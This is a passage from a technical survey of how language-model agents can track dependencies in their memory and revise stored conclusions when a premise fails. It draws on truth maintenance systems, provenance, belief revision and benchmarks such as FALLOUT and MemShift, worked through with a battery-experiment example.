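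StateWise did better than an agent with correct memory, probably because it also verifies other records and checks the final action. Its 93.3% therefore overstates the effect of repairing one record. The corrections also lasted. In sequences of four tasks where only the memory carried over, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks after a repair, compared with 1.0% with the corrupted record.

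A reminder to refresh its information led the agent to do so in 105 of 150 cases, but it reached the correct outcome in only 42.0%, compared with 88.7% for StateWise on the same test. The agent chose what to inspect, and evidently it often missed the record that mattered.

This method suits coding because one command can show whether a branch is protected, whereas no such command can show whether the additive works. The tests also included only one faulty record at a time and used simulated developers to answer the questions.

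### What to check first

Since checks cost time and money, the agent has to choose among them. A simple score for a check is

score = p × s × (1 + n) / c

Here p is the chance that the entry is wrong, s is the chance that the check would reveal the error, n is the number of downstream entries, and c is the number of hours of work the check takes. The 1 counts the entry itself. The score is the expected number of entries that the check would call into question per hour of work.

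In the battery example, D has four downstream entries (Q, R, H and P), Q has three and R has two. Here p covers only an entry's own faults, not those of its premises. Suppose the agent estimates the other values as follows.

| Check | p | s | 1 + n | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q: rerun the script on all six files | 0.20 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| R: repeat the calculation with new code | 0.10 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.24 |
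| D: ask for the chambers' calibration records | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| D: measure some cells again | 0.05 | 0.9 | 5 | 40 | 0.006 |

The agent should rerun the script first, even though more entries depend on D. But rerunning the script and repeating the calculation can't reveal the chamber fault, because both use the temperatures in the table. Once both checks succeed, the agent has little reason to repeat them and should move on to D.

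The score ranks the checks but doesn't determine when to stop checking. The agent also has to compare the time a check takes with the time it is expected to save. If each of the twelve experiments in P takes 50 hours, a fault in D could waste 600 hours. Asking for the calibration records takes one hour and saves an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × 600 = 15 hours. Measuring again saves an expected 0.05 × 0.9 × 600 = 27 hours, which doesn't justify 40 hours of work.

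A warning sign can reverse that decision. Suppose the agent notices that half the cells lose capacity faster than their recorded temperatures explain, so it doubles its estimate of p for D to 0.10. The expected saving rises to 54 hours, and measuring again becomes worthwhile.

If the agent counts only the entries that already exist, it will check too late. In session 2, no entries depend on Q yet, so Q's score is low, even though a check would prevent the most damage then. The agent should also count the entries it expects to build on Q. This fits the finding that early true entries protect a store better than late ones.

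Agents rarely have good estimates of the probabilities, which makes them the weakest part of the calculation. Some systems avoid the problem by checking only what could affect the next decision. EvoBelief runs an experiment only if its outcome could change what the agent does, and fixes in advance what would count for or against the hypothesis. It treats the result as inconclusive if the required condition never occurred. By that standard, the crashed script could not have produced a verdict on all of D.

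An agent may be able to skip many checks by checking only the entries that influence its decisions. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed past decisions with and without each of 2,785 candidate memories and found that most hardly changed the agent's preferred type of action. The test doesn't measure whether a memory is true, so it can only help an agent decide which entries to check.

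However, checking only what affects the next action leaves a serious gap. When the agent prepares the experiments in P, its search may return H and perhaps R, but not D. Removing D from the store would then not change the proposed action, so the agent would conclude that D doesn't matter.

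## Truth maintenance and provenance: the classical methods of retraction

The agent concluded that D didn't matter because its memory held no record that P rests on H, H on R, and R on D. With those links stored, it could have traced P back to D before running an experiment and, after the laboratory's notice, traced D forward to every entry that depends on it. Computer scientists built programs that did this half a century ago. In *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) described attaching a justification to each fact and, when a belief changes, redetermining the status of every belief that depends on it. Doyle published a fuller system in 1979, and *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as a foundation for revising what an agent remembers.

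Doyle (1983) conceded in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* that the name "truth maintenance" is misleading. The system only makes sure that each belief has an acceptable reason. It doesn't establish that the beliefs are true, or even consistent with one another.

### Labels IN and OUT

Each entry in the 1979 system is either IN, which means that the program currently accepts it, or OUT. An OUT entry need not be false, since the program may simply lack a reason to accept it. The labels follow from justifications, each of which has two lists of conditions and a conclusion:

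(entries that must be IN | entries that must be OUT) → conclusion

A justification is valid when all its conditions hold, and an entry needs at least one valid justification to be IN. A premise is an entry whose justification has no conditions.

The second list lets the agent accept something by default. Let F be the entry "the laboratory has reported a fault in D". The agent can accept D while F is OUT and later withdraw D by adding F, without deleting anything. The last column of the table assumes that the agent also has E, an independent experiment on other cells that supports H.

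| Entry | Condition for being IN | Before the notice | After the notice | After the notice, with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | The laboratory reports a fault | OUT | IN | IN |
| D | F is OUT | IN | OUT | OUT |
| Q | D is IN | IN | OUT | OUT |
| R | D and Q are IN | IN | OUT | OUT |
| H | R is IN, or E is IN | IN | OUT | IN |
| P | H is IN | IN | OUT | IN |

Doyle described the relabelling informally, and Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, turned it into an explicit algorithm. In the battery case it runs as follows:

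1. The agent adds F as a premise.
2. The algorithm follows the stored links from F and collects every entry whose label might change: D, Q, R, H and P.
3. It marks F and all of these entries as unknown.
4. It labels each entry as soon as the justifications settle the matter. F has no conditions, so it is IN. D's only justification requires F to be OUT, so D is OUT, and Q and R follow. H is OUT too unless E supports it, and P goes with H.

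The program also stores which justification currently supports each IN entry. If H's current support was already E, the algorithm would leave H and P unchanged. If the laboratory later withdrew its notice, the agent could make F OUT again, and R would return without a new calculation.

Q goes OUT even though the check on D took place. This is correct as long as Q serves as a reason to trust D. The log of the check should be a separate premise that stays IN as a historical record.

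When every justification uses only the first list, the time needed for relabelling grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, according to Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, and usually much more slowly. "Unless" conditions can make the time exponential, because they can form loops. The rules "use chamber A's data unless you use chamber B's" and "use chamber B's data unless you use chamber A's" together have two acceptable labellings, so the program has to choose one. The rule "a recheck of D is due unless a recheck is due" has no acceptable labelling. Beck shows that Doyle's algorithm wrongly marks such an entry IN, treating it as its own support, and that a loop of two entries can keep the algorithm running forever. The battery example contains no loops, so one pass from F to P is enough.

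### Why support must not be circular

Suppose the agent again counts a review's claim, S, as further support for R, although the review only repeats its own preprint. R now has two justifications, one from D and Q and one from S, but S itself rests on R.

When D goes OUT, the program could leave R and S both IN, because each would give the other a valid justification, although no measurement would support either claim. Doyle therefore requires each accepted entry to have a non-circular argument that starts from premises. In Beck's version, there must be an ordering of the accepted entries in which each has a valid justification that uses only earlier ones. R would have to come before S and S before R, so both go OUT. The algorithm gets this result because it marks both as unknown before it relabels them, and an unknown entry can't satisfy a condition that requires it to be IN.

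The rule protects the agent only if the store contains the link from S to R. If the agent recorded the review as an independent source, S is a premise and keeps R IN after D is removed.

### Sets of assumptions

Doyle's labels describe one state of belief at a time. To find out whether H would survive the loss of E, the agent has to withdraw E, relabel, and check H. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) proposed a system that lets the agent check this directly, because it stores with every entry the minimal sets of assumptions needed to derive that entry.

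For this purpose the agent treats three things as assumptions: that the measurements in D are right (D), that the check on D was sound (Q), and that the independent experiment was right (E). H rests on D and Q together, or on E alone, so its label is

{D, Q}, {E}

Each set in an entry's label must be free of known contradictions, and the entry must follow from it. Any other consistent set that yields the entry must contain one of the sets in the label, and no set in the label may contain another.

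The program computes a conclusion's label by taking one set from the label of each entry the conclusion rests on and merging them. It does this for every combination, then drops any merged set that contains a smaller one or a known contradiction. Suppose a progress report includes both R, whose label is {D, Q}, and H. The merged sets are {D, Q} and {D, Q, E}. The program drops the second because it contains the first, so the report's label is {D, Q}. If D fails, the report loses its support, even though H keeps its own.

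The label shows in advance which retractions H can survive:

| Withdrawn | Remaining label of H | Does H keep its support? |
|---|---|---|
| D | {E} | Yes |
| Q | {E} | Yes |
| D and Q | {E} | Yes |
| E | {D, Q} | Yes |
| D and E | none | No |
| Q and E | none | No |

The agent keeps a list of the assumptions it currently accepts and, without relabeling anything, tests whether at least one set in the label lies wholly within that list. After the laboratory's notice, the list contains Q and E. The set {E} lies within it, so H still holds. If the laboratory vindicates D, the agent puts D back on the list. P has the same label as H, so an agent that reads P's label before starting the twelve experiments will see D, however many steps separate D from P.

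Contradictions also do less damage than in Doyle's system, which has to retract one of the conflicting beliefs. Suppose the gain in capacity is 8% according to D and 3% according to E, so they can't both be right. The program records {D, E} as a contradictory set. H keeps its label, because neither {D, Q} nor {E} contains both D and E, and the agent can keep using each experiment separately. Only a conclusion that needs both, such as a pooled estimate, loses its support.

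De Kleer's labels can become very large, because n assumptions form 2^n possible sets. De Kleer considered the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because most sets never come up, and argued that it is hard to construct a problem that forces the program to examine all of them. But a label can grow quickly with far fewer assumptions. If a conclusion needs ten findings and two independent experiments support each finding, any choice of one experiment per finding is enough, so the label holds 2^10 = 1,024 sets. With twenty findings it holds about a million, whereas Doyle's system would need 41 justifications besides those of the experiments. Doyle's labels are better for an agent that only needs to know what to believe now. De Kleer's are worth computing for a few important conclusions, where the agent needs to know beforehand which failures would matter.

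### Provenance polynomials and updated results

Database researchers developed a similar record to show which stored rows a query's answer comes from. They give each input a variable, multiply the variables of inputs that a derivation needs together, and add up alternative derivations. The result is a provenance polynomial. For the hypothesis it is

H = dq + e

Each variable is 1 while its input is available and 0 after the input is withdrawn. With every variable at 1, d × q + e equals 2, the number of separate derivations of H. Setting d = 0 gives 0 × q + e = e, so H depends on E alone. Setting e = 0 as well gives 0, so H has no support left.

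A polynomial keeps details that de Kleer's label discards. If the agent had also derived H from D, Q and a calibration file C, the polynomial would be dq + dqc + e, while the label would still be {D, Q} and {E}. The term dqc matters to someone who wants to find every calculation that used D.

We can use the same expression to answer other questions by changing the variables' values and redefining the two operations. Suppose it takes 40 hours to measure D again, half an hour to rerun the check, and 30 hours to repeat E. If multiplication means adding the hours and addition means taking the smaller total, the expression becomes min(40 + 0.5, 30) = 30, so repeating E is the quickest way to re-establish H.

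The polynomial determines whether R still has support, but not what R's new value should be when only part of D is bad. Databases handle this with incremental view maintenance. A view is the stored result of a query, and when some of the inputs change, the software computes the change in the result instead of running the whole query again. Suppose the 120 cells with the additive kept 81% of their capacity on average, and the 60 of them from the faulty chamber kept 78%. If the store holds the total and the count, the average for the sound cells is

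(120 × 81 − 60 × 78) / (120 − 60) = 84

The software makes the same correction for the cells without the additive and then updates the comparison. This works for sums and averages, but a median requires the individual values. If a language model drew a conclusion from reading the table, there is nothing to subtract, so the model has to read the corrected table and draw a conclusion again.

Some databases also store a count of the derivations behind each result and delete the result when the count reaches zero. This method fails on loops too, because R and the review that repeats it would each keep a count of one forever. The software has to delete both provisionally and then test whether it can derive them from what remains.

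### Minimal change

Truth maintenance starts from recorded reasons, whereas AGM theory starts from the beliefs themselves and describes which of them a rational agent should keep. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the theory its name, published it in 1985. The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that includes everything that follows logically from them (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). This is an idealisation, since no real agent draws every consequence of its beliefs.

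AGM distinguishes three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds a belief p and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, K * p, adds p while keeping the set consistent, and works by first giving up the opposite of p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept that D is faulty, the agent first gives up the belief that D isn't faulty, then adds the belief that it is. It should give up as few other beliefs as possible.

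Minimal change often leaves several options. Suppose the agent believes both that D is sound and that the chamber's calibration records are right, then learns that at least one belief is wrong. Giving up either is enough, and logic alone doesn't determine which to give up. AGM therefore adds an order of entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry. The agent gives up the less entrenched belief, or both if they rank equally. The agent must supply the ranking, subject to conditions set by the theory.

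The most disputed rule of AGM is the recovery postulate, which requires that giving up a belief and then taking it back restores everything lost in between:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

This is reasonable if the laboratory withdraws its notice, because R should then come back with D. In other cases the results are absurd, as in one of the encyclopedia's examples. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. When a reliable source later reports that Cleopatra did have a child, recovery requires the reader to believe again in both the son and the daughter, though the source mentioned neither. This happens because removing a belief p under the postulate leaves behind the belief "if p, then x" for every earlier belief x. Here, the reader has kept "if Cleopatra had a child, then she had a son and a daughter".

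Logicians have found no satisfactory replacement for logically closed sets. A rule called severe withdrawal avoids recovery, but it can remove unrelated beliefs. Of any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without losing the other, even if one is about a parked car and the other is about who wrote *The Tempest*.

The problem is easier to avoid with a belief base, a set that contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently and leaves out their consequences. Suppose one agent's base contains "D is sound" and H, while another's contains "D is sound" and "if D is sound, then H". The two bases have the same consequences, but when both agents learn that D is faulty, the first keeps H and the second loses it. An agent's memory therefore has to distinguish independent beliefs from derived ones, because the beliefs alone don't determine which ones to retract.

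One way to contract a base by p is to find every minimal set of its beliefs that implies p and remove at least one member from each. If the inference steps are taken as certain, those sets for H are {D, Q} and {E}, the same as in de Kleer's label. To give up H, an agent has to give up E and at least one of D and Q.

### Whether an agent needs its reasons

The foundations and coherence views differ on whether an agent needs to store its reasons. On the foundations view, a rational agent holds a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence view, the agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with its other beliefs, wherever it came from. Truth maintenance is the usual example of the first view and AGM of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against equating belief bases with the foundations view, though the two may look alike. It points out that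 coherentists hardly mean that a trivial consequence such as "Paris or Rome is the capital of France" helps to justify anything.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and Gärdenfors argued against relying on stored reasons. Doyle, whose system was one of their targets, summarised their arguments in 1992 to answer them.

One argument comes from psychology experiments, in which people rarely remembered why they believed something and often kept believing it after the evidence for it was discredited. Doyle replied that a useful computer system does not need to imitate people.

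Harman also held that one may keep a belief unless there is a special reason to doubt it. Doyle answered that a system with stored reasons can follow the same policy by giving each belief the default justification "unless someone has directly challenged it". That policy is risky for a research agent. The laboratory's notice challenges D but doesn't mention R, so the agent would keep R, H and P.

Gärdenfors objected mainly that keeping track of reasons is laborious and that people seldom have to withdraw one. Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not compared this work with the work of maintaining an entrenchment order. An order that accurately captured which beliefs support which would have to change with almost every new inference, so maintaining it should take at least about as much work as storing the reasons. Gärdenfors did show that an order can reveal some reasons. If Oscar wears a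 hat only because it is raining, the order can ensure that giving up the belief about the rain also removes the belief about the hat. But the proposed definition of a reason also allows three beliefs to be reasons for one another in a circle.

The argument that reasons are too burdensome to record is weaker for software than for people, because an agent that writes R already has the identifiers of D and Q and can save them in a few words. The better objection to a strict foundations policy is that the records will be incomplete. Liu and Zhao's audit found many entries that the history supported but the stored citations did not, and an agent that discarded every entry without a recorded reason would lose such knowledge. Doyle's reply allows a compromise, since an agent that records reasons doesn't have to act on them in every case. It could withdraw R when D fails, because the link is recorded,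 and keep an old entry with no recorded reason until some evidence counts against it.

### What the methods presuppose

All of these methods depend on someone reporting that D is faulty, and they then trace the consequences only along the links that the agent has stored. If the agent never recorded that R came from D, R stays IN even after D is withdrawn. If it recorded a dependency that doesn't exist, the program withdraws a sound entry.

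The methods also require exact statements. The program treats each entry as a bare symbol, and de Kleer stresses that two forms of the same statement must share one entry. A language model might write "D passed quality control" in one session and "the battery data are clean" in another. The program would treat these as unrelated, so withdrawing one would leave the other in force. Nor can the program withdraw part of an entry. Half of D is sound, but D can only be IN or OUT as a whole. The agent could keep the good half only if it had stored the cells from each chamber as a separate entry.

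Finally, someone has to tell the program which entries conflict. Doyle's system then traces the conflict back through the justifications and withdraws one of the default assumptions behind it. If the conflict rests only on premises, the contradiction stays. Automatic tests of logical consistency don't solve this in general, because they can take exponential time even for simple propositional logic, and for richer languages no method always gives an answer. Everyday text is harder still, because the conflict may be only implied, as in the STALE scenarios. If the laboratory had reported only that one of its temperature chambers gave wrong readings, the agent would have had to infer that this concerned D before it could add F.

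## Tracking dependencies in the memory of language-model agents

Truth maintenance would handle the battery case if the agent had stored the links from D to R, H and P. A language-model agent has to extract such links from logs and messages that people wrote for other purposes. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang and colleagues describe a simulated history in which the agent fails to do this. In session 1, a user pastes a document showing that the software library grouse uses the model aspen, and that aspen carries a signature made with the key onyx. The agent checks all three, and they pass. In session 23, the user mentions a notice revoking onyx. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The memory search returns the entry that grouse passed but nothing about onyx, so the agent publishes grouse even though it no longer passes.

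An object in this benchmark passes only if everything it depends on also passes, so revoking onyx also invalidates aspen and grouse. But the notice mentions only the first object in the chain and the request only the last, a problem Wang and colleagues call the non-locality of invalidation. In the battery project, the laboratory's notice mentions D, and a request a few sessions later might mention only P.

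### Why the retrieved text can't settle the matter

Two copies of the battery agent's memory could differ in one entry, with only one copy recording that the laboratory reported a fault in D. When the user asks the agent to start the experiments in P, the search returns P and H from both copies. The model receives the same text in both cases, so it makes the same decision, or chooses with the same odds if its answers vary. But the agent should hold the experiments back if its memory records the fault and start them otherwise. It can get both cases right only by checking P's premises again, which is work that a memory should save.

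This argument also applies to a more capable model, because its input lacks the same information. Retrieving more text helps only partly. Wang and colleagues gave an agent with a plain fact memory the entire store, both when it wrote entries and when it read them, and it still published 25% of the objects that had a failed premise. An ordinary search sometimes returned an entry about the failed premise, but the agent often failed to connect the pieces of the chain it had. In these cases, it published 199 of the 318 invalid objects that it judged from memory alone.

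### Storing links at writing and following them at reading

Tether, the system that Wang and colleagues built, takes advantage of a difference in timing. When an agent writes a verdict, the premises are usually in view, because someone has just pasted them or the agent has just looked them up. When a premise later fails, the entries that rest on it are long out of view. Tether therefore stores the links at the time of the verdict and uses them at the time of the request:

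1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and a few related entries and updates the store. With each verdict, it saves a list of the exact versions on which the verdict rests.
2. When a notice reports a failure, the model changes the verdict on the object that the notice names. It doesn't have to look for anything that depends on that object.
3. When a request arrives, ordinary code follows the links through the whole store, including entries that the search did not return. It looks for passing verdicts that rest, directly or through others, on a version with a failed or unsettled verdict, or on a version for which the store mentions a newer release.
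4. The agent receives the same entries as it would without Tether, except that those verdicts now read "unsettled" instead of "passed". It never sees the links.

In the battery project, the agent stores Q, the verdict on D, in session 2. In session 15, it computes R, verifies the calculation, and stores a passing verdict on R with a link to D. The laboratory's notice arrives in session 20, and the agent changes Q from "passed" to "failed". In session 22, a colleague asks for results to put in a report, and the search returns R's verdict without Q. Before the model reads R's verdict, the code follows the link from R to D, finds that D failed, and changes R's verdict to "unsettled". The agent now has a reason to check R before reporting it. Verdicts on H and P would also become unsettled, because their links lead through R to D.

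Following the links took about 0.07 milliseconds per request in the tests. The code recomputes the result each time, so if the laboratory withdrew its notice and the agent restored Q, R would read "passed" again at the next request.

Two variants did worse than Tether. In one, the agent received the linked entries and had to draw the conclusion itself. It made fewer checks but published 2.6% of the objects with a failed premise, compared with 0.3% for Tether. In the other, the system saved the "unsettled" verdicts to memory, so the model that updated the store read verdicts that no session had established. It sometimes changed them back to "passed" and left more of the failed objects themselves marked as passing. Unsafe publications rose to 2.0%.

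Tether is also cruder than the classical systems. If an independent experiment E also supports H, Doyle's program keeps H after D fails. Tether treats every premise on the list as necessary, so it would mark H as unsettled and cause an unnecessary check. The rule about newer releases causes more unnecessary checks. It withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct, and even after a successful recheck, it withdraws the verdict again at the next request.

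### The FALLOUT benchmark

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues wrote FALLOUT, a program that generates worlds of linked objects and long conversations about them. The worlds cover software, manufacturing and research pipelines. A model that is not told what the test is about plays the user. It pastes in documents that state the links and later passes on failure notices, sometimes as an aside while asking for something else. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it invalidates. The agent can check any object with a tool that takes the object's premises into account but returns only "passes" or "does not pass".

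The main test had 60 worlds and 720 requests to publish a total of 2,903 objects. Every system worked from the same conversations. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and was told to check only what its memory left unsettled. The plain fact memory in the table is Tether without links. "Global flush" treats every earlier verdict as unsettled after any failure.

| Memory | Published despite a failed premise | Checks per object | Checks per unaffected object |
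|---|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Global flush | 0.3% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Tether published 4 of the 1,364 objects with a failed premise and used 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. In the research worlds alone, the plain fact memory published 60% of such objects, while Tether published almost none.

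Flushing every verdict was just as safe but took 32% more checks, because the agent also rechecked nearly every object that no failure had affected. The difference would probably grow in a long project, since more failures would occur and each flush would discard sound verdicts too.

The agent published far fewer invalid objects with A-Mem and Graphiti than with Mem0, mainly because it rechecked most objects regardless of what the memory system returned. A-Mem supplied about sixteen times as much text as Tether, and that text mentioned the failed premise for over 99% of the affected objects. Graphiti stores facts as relations between two things, but a statement such as "onyx is revoked" concerns only one, so 56 of 240 failures left no fact about the failed object in its store. In a harder version of the test, the researchers told the agent to rely on its memory. It then published 37% of the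 objects whose premise had failed when using A-Mem, 26% when using Graphiti and 12% when using Tether.

FALLOUT suits Tether well because the same team designed both, the documents state every link in a plain sentence, and the rule for passing is the one Tether applies. But the benchmark may understate how many checks Tether saves. Nearly two thirds of the objects in the requests had failed or had a failed premise, and Tether saves checks only on the others, so the saving should exceed 37% where failures are rarer.

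Links can't pass on a failure that the agent never recorded. Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security notices for Go software. When the user forwarded a notice and asked for a recheck, the agent published no objects with a failed premise using Tether, but published 62% of them using the plain fact memory. When the user mentioned the notice in passing, the agent usually failed to mark the affected versions, and with either memory it published about two thirds of them. With Tether, it still published no objects that rested on those versions, but only because of a rule that applied when the store happened to mention a newer release. Without that rule, it would have published 54% of those objects.

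Tether's results therefore depend heavily on the model that writes the entries. With the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Tether published 30% of the objects that had a failed premise. That model left 22% of the failures mentioned in passing unrecorded, compared with 1.7% for gpt-6-luna, and missed about 7% of the links.

### Links that arrive in another session

In the main test, the user stated the links in the same message that asked for the check. Research records rarely present links this way. For example, the agent might store R in session 15 and learn only in session 17, from a colleague's message, that the table it used was an early release of D. To test such cases, Wang and colleagues generated 20 more worlds in which some links arrived in a session of their own.

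| When the user stated the links | Links stored | Tether: published despite a failed premise | Plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the request for the check | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| Earlier | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| Later | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

When the links came before the verdict, the model had to find them among the entries retrieved for the session when it wrote the verdict. It stored all 274 links that the search returned and none of the 52 it missed. When the links came after the verdict, the model had to reopen a verdict that nothing else in the session had changed. It attached 162 of the 236 links whose verdict it could see, and left most of the others in the store as separate facts that the code couldn't follow. The instructions may partly explain this, because they called for an update only when a session changed an entry's standing.

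Missing links explain nearly all of the damage. Tether published 1 of 370 objects with a failed premise when the chain was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Supplying the true links reduced the overall rate from 9.1% to 0.2%. The 22.1% is imprecise because it comes from few worlds, but the direction is clear. A-Mem and Graphiti stayed at about 2% to 3% in these worlds because the agent checked more than 90% of objects. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent that must not make a single mistake should still check everything if its links may be incomplete.

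### More than two states

An agent that finds an entry marked "unsettled" has little idea what to do with it. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system from some of the same researchers, uses four states. An active entry supports current decisions. An entry that needs verification rests on something that has changed. A historical-only entry records a past decision, and a superseded entry is one that newer evidence has replaced. The system deletes nothing. For questions about the present, it adds 0.12 to the search scores of active entries and 0.04 to those of entries that need verification, and it subtracts 0.10 for historical-only entries and 0.22 for superseded ones. For questions about the past, it favours the older entries.

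The type of link determines each item's new state. Suppose the agent stored "D is sound" as a claim, D supports R, R supports H, and the agent used H to make P. After the notice, the claim about D becomes superseded, R and H need verification, and P becomes historical-only. These labels suit a research agent, which should recompute R but may want to keep P as a record of what it once intended.

The evidence that following links improves answers is weaker here than in FALLOUT. Wang and colleagues wrote 100 cases, each with six old entries, one new observation and three questions. PACMI answered 3 of the 300 questions wrongly, while the best alternative, a system modelled on A-Mem, got 29 wrong. Without propagation along the links, PACMI made 11 errors, but the difference has a p-value of 0.057, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Removing the component that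 tests whether a question assumes an outdated fact had a much larger effect, raising the number of errors on such questions from 3 to 50 out of 100.

The small stores probably explain why the links mattered so little. With only six old entries in the store, PACMI's search put the new observation in the prompt 98.7% of the time, so the model could usually infer the consequences without the links. In a store with thousands of entries, the notice about D and a request about P would seldom appear together. A test with larger stores might therefore show a clear benefit from the links, but nobody has run one with PACMI.

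Each case also came with its links already marked, always in the same two-link chain, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could find them. According to the Tether paper, MemTX, which repairs the entries derived from a retracted belief, also relies on declared links. The same paper describes MemLineage as a defence against memory poisoning that blocks an action if its justification traces back to an untrusted source. If the seller's false claim about D had led to R, such a defence would need a stored link from R back to the web page.

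### Noticing a change and finding the new value

Once the agent knows that R is unsettled, it still needs a correct value for R. In FALLOUT, one call to the checking tool is enough. No such tool exists for the battery data, so the agent has to derive R again. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, separately measures whether an agent recognizes that a value is unsettled and whether it then finds the correct one.

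Each test world contains a year of one invented person's email, messages, calendar, contacts, tasks and notes. The assistant derives 48 values from these records. Most are simple facts, such as an employer, but six depend on the person's own definitions. For instance, a contact counts as important if they attended at least five one-off meetings in the last 90 days. The researchers then revise some records, delete others, or change a definition, and compare the assistant's values with the correct ones.

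Let m be the share of changed values that the memory fails to notice. Let r be the share of the noticed ones that it derives correctly, and a the share of the unnoticed ones that are right anyway, for example because a new record prompted a new entry. The accuracy on changed values is then

accuracy = (1 − m) r + m a

Noticing more changes therefore improves accuracy little if the agent usually can't work out the new value. If a = 0, catching every change instead of half of them raises accuracy from 12.5% to 25% when r = 0.25, and from 47.5% to 95% when r = 0.95.

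In one extreme case, after a definition changed, a memory that never detected changes had about 7.5% of the affected values right. A memory that detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to derive the values again had about 6.7% right. A test of final answers alone would rate the two as equally bad and would not show that they needed different fixes. When exact code derived the values instead of the model, nearly all of them were right.

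None of the four open-weight models derived more than 25% of the changed definition-based values correctly, while exact code derived at least 91%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 92% after a revision of the records, but only when it received every relevant record, which took up to 44,000 tokens per value. It reached 50% when it received a selection of the records. Having the model write a program and running that program on the structured records also improved accuracy, and used fewer tokens. This raised Qwen's accuracy on these values by 57 percentage points after a revision, compared with 83 points for exact code.

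R is like the definition-based values because it summarises measurements from 240 cells. The battery agent should therefore store the script that computed R along with the link to D. After the notice, it could exclude the faulty chamber's cells and rerun the script, which is much more reliable than having a model estimate the new difference from the table.

### Why a log of what the agent read is not enough

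Automatically logging every file and entry that the agent opened while producing R is not enough to establish the links. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of records of agents' work, that software can log that an agent used a file, but whether the result depends on the file is a question about what would have happened without it. Answering that question requires a rerun with the file removed or altered, as StateWise does with stored records.

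Suppose the agent opens D, Q and the manual for the test equipment before it computes R. The log lists all three, but an error in the manual might not affect R. Asking the agent to name its sources is even less reliable, because it may name sources that played no part in the result or omit an entry that did. Wang and colleagues recommend marking each link as logged, inferred afterwards, or declared by the agent, so that nobody mistakes a guess for a recorded fact. They also distinguish influence from support. A false entry can cause an action without justifying it, so finding out why the agent started P requires different links from checking whether H is justified.

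Lists of sources can also omit relevant records. Xu and colleagues tested links made from the records that the model cited when it derived each value. These links missed 17% of the changed values when the researchers revised some records, and 32% in the test with new definitions. Nearly all the misses came from records that entered or left a definition's scope after the model had written the value. For example, a fifth meeting in October makes Ben an important contact, but a list of sources from September can't include that meeting. Similarly, if R is meant to cover every cell tested with the additive, it becomes out of date when the laboratory tests 60 more, even though none of its listed sources has changed.

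An entry of this kind depends on a search condition as well as on particular records. Xu and colleagues therefore tried linking each entry to all the records its definition covers. For definition-based values that had changed, accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher with these links than with links to cited records. Links to entire sources, such as the whole calendar, also caught nearly every change, but they marked over 99% of the unchanged values for recomputation. Links to the true dependencies would have marked 4% to 17%, depending on the type of change.

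### Missing links and false ones

An agent that extracts links from free text will miss some and invent others. To compare the costs, Wang and colleagues damaged Tether's links on purpose. When they deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the links, Tether published 5.8%, 10.5% or 21.2% of the objects with a failed premise. The risk grows with distance, because one missing link breaks the whole chain. If the agent loses each link with probability p, a chain of d links is incomplete with probability

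1 − (1 − p)^d

Three links connect P to D, through H and R. If the agent misses one link in ten, the chance that D's failure doesn't reach P is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

False links did less harm. Adding about one false link for every five real ones doubled the checks on unaffected objects, from 0.15 to 0.30 each, but hardly changed the rate of unsafe publications. Tether itself invented almost no links in these tests, which was easier because every relation was stated in the documents. A research log may never contain a sentence such as "H rests on R", so the agent would have to infer the link from the order of its work or the wording of H.

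When the agent is unsure about a link, it can weigh the two costs. Suppose the premise later fails. If the agent stored the link, it rechecks the dependent entry at a cost of c hours, whether or not the link was real. If it left the link out, it loses L hours with probability p, the chance that the link was real. Storing the link is better when

p > c / L

If the twelve experiments in P would waste 600 hours and a recheck takes 40 hours of new measurements, the agent should store any link that is more than about 7% likely to be real. If the recheck only takes an hour to rerun a script, the threshold falls below 0.2%. By this calculation an agent should store many doubtful links, but the rechecks they trigger add up. If fifty entries are linked to D and most of those links are false, the laboratory's notice still triggers fifty rechecks, which is close to a global flush.

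## Repairing a contaminated memory

By session 20, the battery agent's store holds D, Q, R, H and P, along with hundreds of entries unrelated to D. Even if the agent has followed its links to identify the entries that depend on D, it still has to repair the store, and each method has its own drawbacks.

| Repair | What it leaves behind | Sound material it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Delete D | R, H, P and any summary that repeats them | The measurements from the 120 good cells |
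| Quarantine D, so that searches no longer return it | The same entries as deletion | None, because the agent can bring D back |
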